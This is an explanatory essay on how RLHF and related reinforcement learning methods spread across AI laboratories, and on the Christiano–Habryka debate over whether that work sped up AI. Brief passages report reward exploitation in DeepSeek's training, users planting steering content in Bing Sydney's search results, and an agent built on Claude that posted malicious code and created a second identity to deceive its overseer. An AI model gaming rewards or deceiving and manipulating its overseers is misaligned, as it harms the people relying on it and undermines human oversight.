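If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, and the rest earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. DeepSeek kept a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. But it replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could gradually move far from where it started.

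Rewarding correct answers is closer to older reinforcement learning, in which a formula supplied the reward, than to learning from human judgements. Even so, DeepSeek knew of OpenAI's work. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, though it kept the details secret. DeepSeek had introduced its GRPO algorithm for mathematics several months earlier, so GRPO can't have come from o1. But o1's success may well have encouraged the company to use GRPO on a much larger scale.

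### How much human preference data matters now

Lambert, writing in February 2026, says that training on preferences mostly affects a model's style and gives a smaller gain in its abilities, while checkable rewards raise performance on problems with definite answers. He still considers RLHF crucial for developers who want the best possible model. He also led the Tülu 3 project, whose results for its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, fit this description:

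| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Average of all tests, including safety | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

Preference training greatly improved answers to open-ended requests but made mathematics slightly worse. Training with checkable rewards then more than made up for that loss. DeepSeek found a similar pattern in R1, the assistant it developed after R1-Zero. The last stage of training raised R1's AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6 but its AIME score only from 78.1 to 79.8. That stage combined both kinds of reward, so the gains can't all be attributed to preference rewards. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because the model began to exploit them during longer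 training.

In both projects, though, AI models made most or all of the comparisons. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions, and the team turned these ratings into more than 270,000 pairs of answers for the smallest model. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs judged by its earlier assistant, DeepSeek-V3. It had V3 judge each pair four times and varied the order of the answers, since the order can affect the verdict. Anthropic had similarly replaced human judgements of harm with AI judgements in 2022.

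Human comparisons therefore matter much less as direct training data in these two recipes than in InstructGPT or Llama 2. They may still matter indirectly, because companies trained some of the AI judges on human preferences. Commercial practice is harder to assess. Lambert and colleagues found in November 2024 that developers had not released the data used for this later training for any of the 50 top-ranked models on a popular public leaderboard.

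An experiment by the Allen Institute suggests that its use of GPT-4o did not make it heavily dependent on OpenAI. The team trained models on the same 10,000 prompts with labels from different AI judges. Models trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3 across the tests, and models trained on labels from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B averaged 57.2. The team chose GPT-4o partly because it was cheap and convenient, and could have switched to Llama with almost no loss in performance.

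### Moving staff and shared text

Researchers have also moved between the laboratories. Nat McAleese and Maja Trebacz worked on GopherCite and Sparrow at DeepMind. In 2024 they and Jan Leike co-wrote an OpenAI paper on training models to find mistakes in code. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic that May. John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper and a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, followed him to Anthropic in August. He left in February 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

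Amelia Glaese's move to OpenAI shows how hard it has become to trace an idea. In December 2024, two years after Sparrow, she was the last author of an OpenAI paper on "deliberative alignment", which trains models to reason about written safety policies before they answer. She may have brought an interest in written rules from her work on Sparrow. But Anthropic had published its constitution two years before the OpenAI paper, and OpenAI had its own reasons to write policies for its models. Her authorship of both papers doesn't show which of these mattered most.

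The same is true of smaller groups. Lambert is credited as a co-author of TRL, which started from OpenAI's design, and he later led Tülu 3, which combined PPO from OpenAI, DPO from Stanford and a base model from Meta. One researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* thought R1 might have inspired almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 up to that point. By then DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had started with a method descended from PPO, was influencing other researchers.

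A developer can now depend on OpenAI by training on text that OpenAI's models wrote, even without hiring its staff or using its products. Scientific American reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek told the R1 paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have picked up some of their knowledge that way. Any new assistant trained on recent web text could likewise learn some of ChatGPT's habits, even if its developers had never read a paper on RLHF.

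## What shared descent means for credit and blame

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano published a defence of the work he had done on RLHF at OpenAI. Oliver Habryka challenged it in the comments. Both men wanted to make advanced AI less dangerous and thought ChatGPT had sped up AI development. They disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF, and about whether anyone else would soon have developed the method. The second question depends on how closely other laboratories' projects were related to OpenAI's.

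### Christiano's defence

Since 2015 Christiano had thought the simplest plausible way to make AI safe was for people to judge a system's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a system might behave well only until it could overpower the people correcting it. He worked on RLHF partly so that researchers who doubted human judgements were affordable would become interested in these deeper problems.

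The main charge against Christiano was that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF did not yet add much to companies' income, because imitation learning worked nearly as well. It would matter more as models improved, but by then companies would develop it for their own reasons. He also expected safety researchers to accidentally contribute only a small part of total progress, since they were a small fraction of the field and weren't trying to speed it up.

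He also doubted that this kind of delay would be worth much. He thought that if models had stayed hard to use, people would have underestimated them for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed. He compared deliberately keeping AI unhelpful to opposing improvements in the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and the public would resist new ones.

### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF

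Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, so he was baffled that Christiano could call it commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's release. Christiano thought other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the more capable GPT-3.5 models, trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, and made it easy to try, whereas it had offered GPT-3 mainly to software developers. Most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since 2020, or even how good GPT-3 already was. Christiano thought the effect "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only on good example dialogues.

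He had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003, which went through RLHF, was a real but modest improvement over text-davinci-002, which learned by imitation. OpenAI's labellers had shown a stronger preference for InstructGPT over its imitation-only version, but they saw competing answers to the same request. Someone trying a chatbot for the first time sees one answer and compares it with whatever they expected from a computer, so a clear preference in the laboratory could make little difference to public excitement.

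*Is AI alignment on track?* takes the much stronger position that without RLHF there would be no ChatGPT and no Claude. It argues that untuned models are useless to almost everyone because they are erratic, invent facts and don't follow instructions. That is a fair description of many untuned models, but the alternative Christiano had in mind was a model fine-tuned on good dialogues.

Habryka had a better argument about bad answers. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was their controversial remarks, and that good example dialogues would have been harder to produce and given developers less control. Christiano thought the biggest problem was that the underlying models were far weaker. He said example dialogues actually specify the desired behaviour in finer detail, but agreed that training on them works less well.

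In February, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took it as an example of what a company would get from the next best method. Habryka called the chatbot "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF. He also noted that 4chan users had been playing with ChatGPT for a while with much less disastrous results.

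Gwern agreed that a model's scores on tame tests do little to predict its behavior when people try to abuse it. But he pointed out that Sydney could search the web and that users were trying to fill its search results with material that would steer it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done its supervised training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had been trained with RLHF.

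Sydney is weak evidence for Habryka's general claim because the comparison rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained it and can't separate the effect of RLHF from the effects of web search and poor training data. Sydney does show that a company without RLHF needs some other dependable way to prevent bad replies, such as the classifiers Google already had in LaMDA.

### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

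Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, mostly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. At first Christiano found this "totally unreasonable". He argued that if ChatGPT deserved that much credit, so did GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and many other things, and their effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment.

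Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, and that it could vary from year to year by about half. He attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to the success of particular products. To be worth $10 billion, ChatGPT had to account for 8% to 20% of that amount.

Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. He said he would probably accept an increase of 2–5%, and he pointed out a flaw in his own objection. When causes are independent, it is their variances that add up, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes can each move it by $10 billion:

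100 × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)²

That settled most of the argument about money, but Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the money would speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Christiano thought an increase of 2–5% might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka thought the money that followed ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, and so would speed it up three to five times as much per dollar. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse.

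| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | About $10 billion, broadly defined | About $10 billion |
| Delay to AGI without ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small | At least half |

In February, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after UBS analysts estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

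The delays in the table are for the release of ChatGPT, so they overstate what either man blamed on RLHF. Multiplying Habryka's original figure by the share he attributed to RLHF gives at least four to eight weeks. The table's delays are also much shorter than the time another laboratory would have needed to produce a similar assistant. If DeepMind had taken an extra year to build one, chips and other research would still have advanced during that year, so AGI need not have come a year later.

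Much later, Christiano added a footnote to his defence because readers had interpreted it very differently. He would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He still thought people overestimated how much RLHF changes a system's behaviour compared with the training developers would otherwise have used.

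The footnote covers one man's work at one company. Neither he nor Habryka estimated the effect of removing everything that descended from the 2017 paper, including work at DeepMind and Anthropic, and that effect could be considerably larger.

### Did any other laboratory have RLHF?

Christiano said that someone was definitely going to develop RLHF sooner or later. Habryka answered that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was about two and a half years, so rivals had even longer than he said. He didn't count Anthropic because it had "in substantial parts the same employees". Anthropic did employ two of the 2017 paper's authors, though far more people had come to it from OpenAI's work on scaling.

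The claim overlooks DeepMind, which published GopherCite and Sparrow, both trained with RLHF, before ChatGPT came out. Filan's July 2022 interview with Geoffrey Irving shows that these were part of a larger effort. Irving had also co-written a paper on how to tell when a reward model is unsure of its scores. His team was repeatedly using one language model to provoke another into mistakes, having people check the results, and retraining its detectors on what they found.

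Irving's team worked inside a laboratory that was trying to build more capable AI, although Habryka could have said that a safety team wasn't the kind of group he meant. DeepMind's Interactive Agents team, which used human judgements for practical reasons, also had its own RLHF system by the month of ChatGPT's release.

Later in the exchange, Habryka set a stricter test, saying he would be more impressed by RLHF teams elsewhere that were "not directly downstream of your organizational involvement", or not influenced by Christiano's opinions. DeepMind's safety team clearly fails this test because it collaborated with Christiano and because Irving had worked at OpenAI. The Interactive Agents team comes closer to passing, and the university teams in Heidelberg and Darmstadt do better still, although they never built a general assistant. Habryka was wrong that no other capabilities lab had an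 RLHF pipeline, but his reason for discounting Anthropic also applies to much of DeepMind's work.

Christiano's own example of a likely replacement was John Schulman at OpenAI, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

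Christiano's team bears less responsibility for ChatGPT if he was right about Schulman, but OpenAI's responsibility is unchanged. The example also doesn't show what other companies would have done.

### LeCun's claim that the technology was shared

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a broader claim in the same month. According to *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*, ZDNet's report of his remarks on Zoom, LeCun said OpenAI was not particularly ahead of other laboratories. He said Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar technology, and there was "no secret behind it".

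LeCun's claim that several companies could have released something like ChatGPT was much closer to the truth about language models in general than about RLHF. If it were true of both, removing OpenAI would have changed little. But Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Google's LaMDA, the assistants those two companies had most recently described, used no reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT not particularly innovative* supports him on language models by noting that Google invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind them, in 2017, but its example of an established human-feedback method is OpenAI's own earlier work.

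Labs can also share a technology because they all learned it from the same source. RLHF was no secret by 2023 partly because OpenAI had published detailed instructions. LeCun's claim is therefore reasonable evidence that rivals could follow ChatGPT quickly, as Meta did with Llama 2, but poor evidence about what they would have had without OpenAI's papers.

LeCun also had an obvious interest in playing down a competitor's success. In *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'*, Carpenter (2023) wrote that the ZDNet headline read like "sour grapes", but thought it raised worthwhile points about the value of technology, application and user experience. This is close to Christiano's explanation of why ChatGPT succeeded. The same article mentions a report that Microsoft would invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. That sum matches Habryka's only by coincidence, since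 he was estimating for the whole industry and denied claiming that ChatGPT brought $10 billion to OpenAI in particular.

### How to count related laboratories

An example with invented numbers shows why the relationships matter. Suppose a safety team develops the full recipe for a chat assistant, and we want to know whether anyone else would have had it by the end of 2023. Two other laboratories each have a 50% chance, and outsiders together have a 20% chance. If all three are independent of one another and of the team, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%, so:

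chance that someone succeeds = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 80%

Now suppose that both laboratories could succeed only by building on the team's work. Without the team, only the outsiders' 20% chance would remain. Counting three possible inventors would make the team look replaceable when it was nearly indispensable.

| Dependence on the team | Chance without the team | Difference the team made |
|---|---|---|
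| Neither laboratory depends on it | 80% | 20 points |
| One depends on it completely | 60% | 40 points |
| Both depend on it partly, so each chance falls to 25% | 55% | 45 points |
| Both depend on it completely | 20% | 80 points |

The real laboratories are in the middle of the table, and their exact position depends on whose work we imagine removing. Anthropic would have been badly set back without OpenAI's research up to 2020. DeepMind would still have had the 2017 algorithm if OpenAI had stopped work after that year, but not if its joint project with OpenAI had never happened.

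The deadline also matters, because a later one makes a team look more replaceable even though its work is the same. A 20% chance by the end of 2023 is compatible with near certainty by 2030, so Christiano could be right that RLHF was bound to come, and Habryka could also be right that OpenAI brought it forward considerably.

### Why credit and blame usually rise together

The last column of the table applies to benefits and harms alike. The team deserves little credit for helpful assistants, and little blame for any race those assistants started, if it made only 20 points of difference, but a lot of both if it made 80. Habryka complained that people had defended RLHF research by saying others would do it anyway, while also saying that their own work made a difference and probably wouldn't have happened otherwise.

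Christiano answered that doing something early can bring benefits before it does harm. His team had developed RLHF before it had much commercial value, and he thought companies would have developed it once it mattered to them. Safety researchers therefore got an early start on the next problems, while products arrived only slightly sooner. He also thought it was good to steer developers towards a cleaner and more flexible method before they settled on a cruder one.

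This reply is coherent, but it depends on safety researchers having used the extra time well. Christiano admitted that they often couldn't, and that this was the strongest argument against the value of his work. Most of the follow-up research worked poorly on models at GPT-3's level and seemed to start working only with later ones. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on methods better suited to small models.

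That admission reduces the credit but not the blame. The more likely companies were to develop RLHF themselves, the weaker the case for assigning scarce safety researchers to it. Christiano still has a reply, since his team also learned how to run such projects, and he thought that experience would help with later safety methods, even very different ones.

### The method, the models and the release

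ChatGPT resulted from at least three separate acts, and different people were responsible for each. Much of the argument about OpenAI's responsibility treats these acts as a single decision.

The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the human-feedback method together, so DeepMind's team deserves a large share of any credit or blame for it. DeepMind bears much less responsibility for applying the method to language, which OpenAI did first among the large laboratories, and none for the decision to release ChatGPT.

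DeepMind's researchers also knew that such work could speed up AI. Irving had accepted this in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so hindsight can't explain his answer to Filan. He divided the safety problem into getting AI systems to explain themselves honestly at all, and making the explanations good enough for people with limited time and imperfect judgement to oversee complicated systems. He mostly worked on the second problem, and because he thought safety required solving both, he felt "sort of forced into" work that also made AI more capable. He said the justification had to be that people's understanding of AI would keep pace with AI itself.

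Christiano thought critics had a better case against scaling language models than against RLHF. To him, the big argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped to train language models in the first place. Two of Anthropic's founders have described a safety motive for scaling, though GPT-3 can look like a demonstration of scale unrelated to safety. In a video conversation that Anthropic published, Dario Amodei said that "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that earlier ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Chris Olah added that the scaling work was part of the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, whose members thought they needed to forecast trends in AI for people to take them, and safety, seriously. Amodei agreed.

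If this is accurate, safety-motivated research contributed to assistants that never used RLHF. For example, Meta built the largest version of BlenderBot 3 on a model designed to match GPT-3. The remark calls for some caution, because the founders were looking back after language models had made their company successful, and Olah immediately gave a second reason. Part of it fits Christiano's history, since his first attempt used a weaker kind of language model and had disappointing results. But this doesn't establish that RLHF was the main reason OpenAI paid for GPT-3, and OpenAI soon had a commercial reason too, because it sold access to the model.

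Christiano thought it reasonable to call the third act, the release of ChatGPT, "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". But he attributed its impact to the gap between what language models could do and what the public thought they could do, and he thought that gap would have closed anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. On this view, the release made the public aware of what the models could do a few months earlier, and the researchers who had developed RLHF years before had little to do with the timing.

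Habryka would not separate them so cleanly. If companies were afraid to release chatbots that said offensive things, a method for controlling what chatbots said made a release more likely. He also recalled arguing for two years that RLHF would remove a commercial bottleneck. As he remembered it, Christiano had thought an effect as large as ChatGPT's quite unlikely, since researchers focused on capabilities would otherwise have been working on RLHF already. Habryka said he might be misremembering the details. If his memory is right, at least one person foresaw the main harm that critics now attribute to the research, which matters for blame but not for whether the research caused the harm.

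### Blaming safety research as a whole

Some critics go further and argue that practical safety work in general speeds up AI, because it makes systems more useful to customers and more acceptable to investors and governments. For them it hardly matters whether DeepMind and Anthropic were independent of OpenAI, since safety researchers at all three worked on human feedback.

The teams in Heidelberg and Darmstadt, and at Google and Meta, had practical reasons for collecting human feedback. Their work suggests that research on human feedback for text would have continued even if no one had worried about dangerous AI, though probably more slowly and perhaps without reinforcement learning for some time.

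*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* objects to a different version of the charge, which blames the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky or the effective altruism movement for starting AI development. The essay accepts that DeepMind and OpenAI accelerated progress, but points out that they also brought an early focus on safety. It imagines a history in which nobody took AGI seriously and the public learned about language models only in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's actual release. That delay is far longer than Habryka's 16 weeks, but the scenario also removes far more than one product. It is a story, not a forecast, and the essay warns against reasoning from fictional evidence.

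People who openly set out to make AI more powerful did much more to speed it up than safety researchers did, which raises the question of why anyone would single out the safety researchers. *What just happened?* argues for holding alignment researchers accountable precisely because they think about their effect on the world more seriously than any comparable community. This is a reason to expect more of them, but it doesn't change how many weeks they shifted AI's timeline, and an argument about blame can easily confuse the two.

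### What Christiano said in 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. By November he was more worried, and told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover within the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time if development didn't slow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him on the laboratories' work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now."

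Christiano has also been blunt about RLHF's limits. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called it a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a model for scoring highly and doesn't teach it to want to help. Christiano's example was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation and then created a second identity to persuade the person in charge of the project to accept it.

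Neither the warnings nor the criticism means he changed his mind about his earlier research. Since 2015 he had expected simple versions of RLHF to run into difficulties, and his September statement doesn't revisit whether RLHF sped up AI. Critics of his decision to join the board did return to the larger issue in the comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. One wrote that the most important lesson of the past decade was how companies building AGI had "so heavily captured" AI safety. Another thought it unethical to do any technical work for OpenAI, because the company would use it to advance capabilities, but considered a board seat defensible.

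Christiano's reasoning in 2023 explains how he could call for a halt in 2026 yet be relaxed about a few days' acceleration before 2021. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems that were close to being dangerous, so time would be worth much more then than in 2018, when few people were working on the problem. If RLHF moved the whole schedule forward by a few days, it shortened the early years, and the critical period at the end could still be just as long.

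That reasoning fails if ChatGPT shortened the critical period too. Habryka feared in 2023 that it had, by drawing Microsoft and Google into a race that would make caution and regulation harder. Christiano told Patel that slowing down would now be painful and have serious downsides, partly because someone might steal a laboratory's most powerful systems, or the techniques for building them, while it waited. He didn't blame ChatGPT for this. But if competition is now one of the main obstacles to slowing down, the number of companies ChatGPT brought into the race may matter more than the weeks it took off the schedule. In that case, neither man's estimate of those weeks is enough to determine how much harm ChatGPT did.
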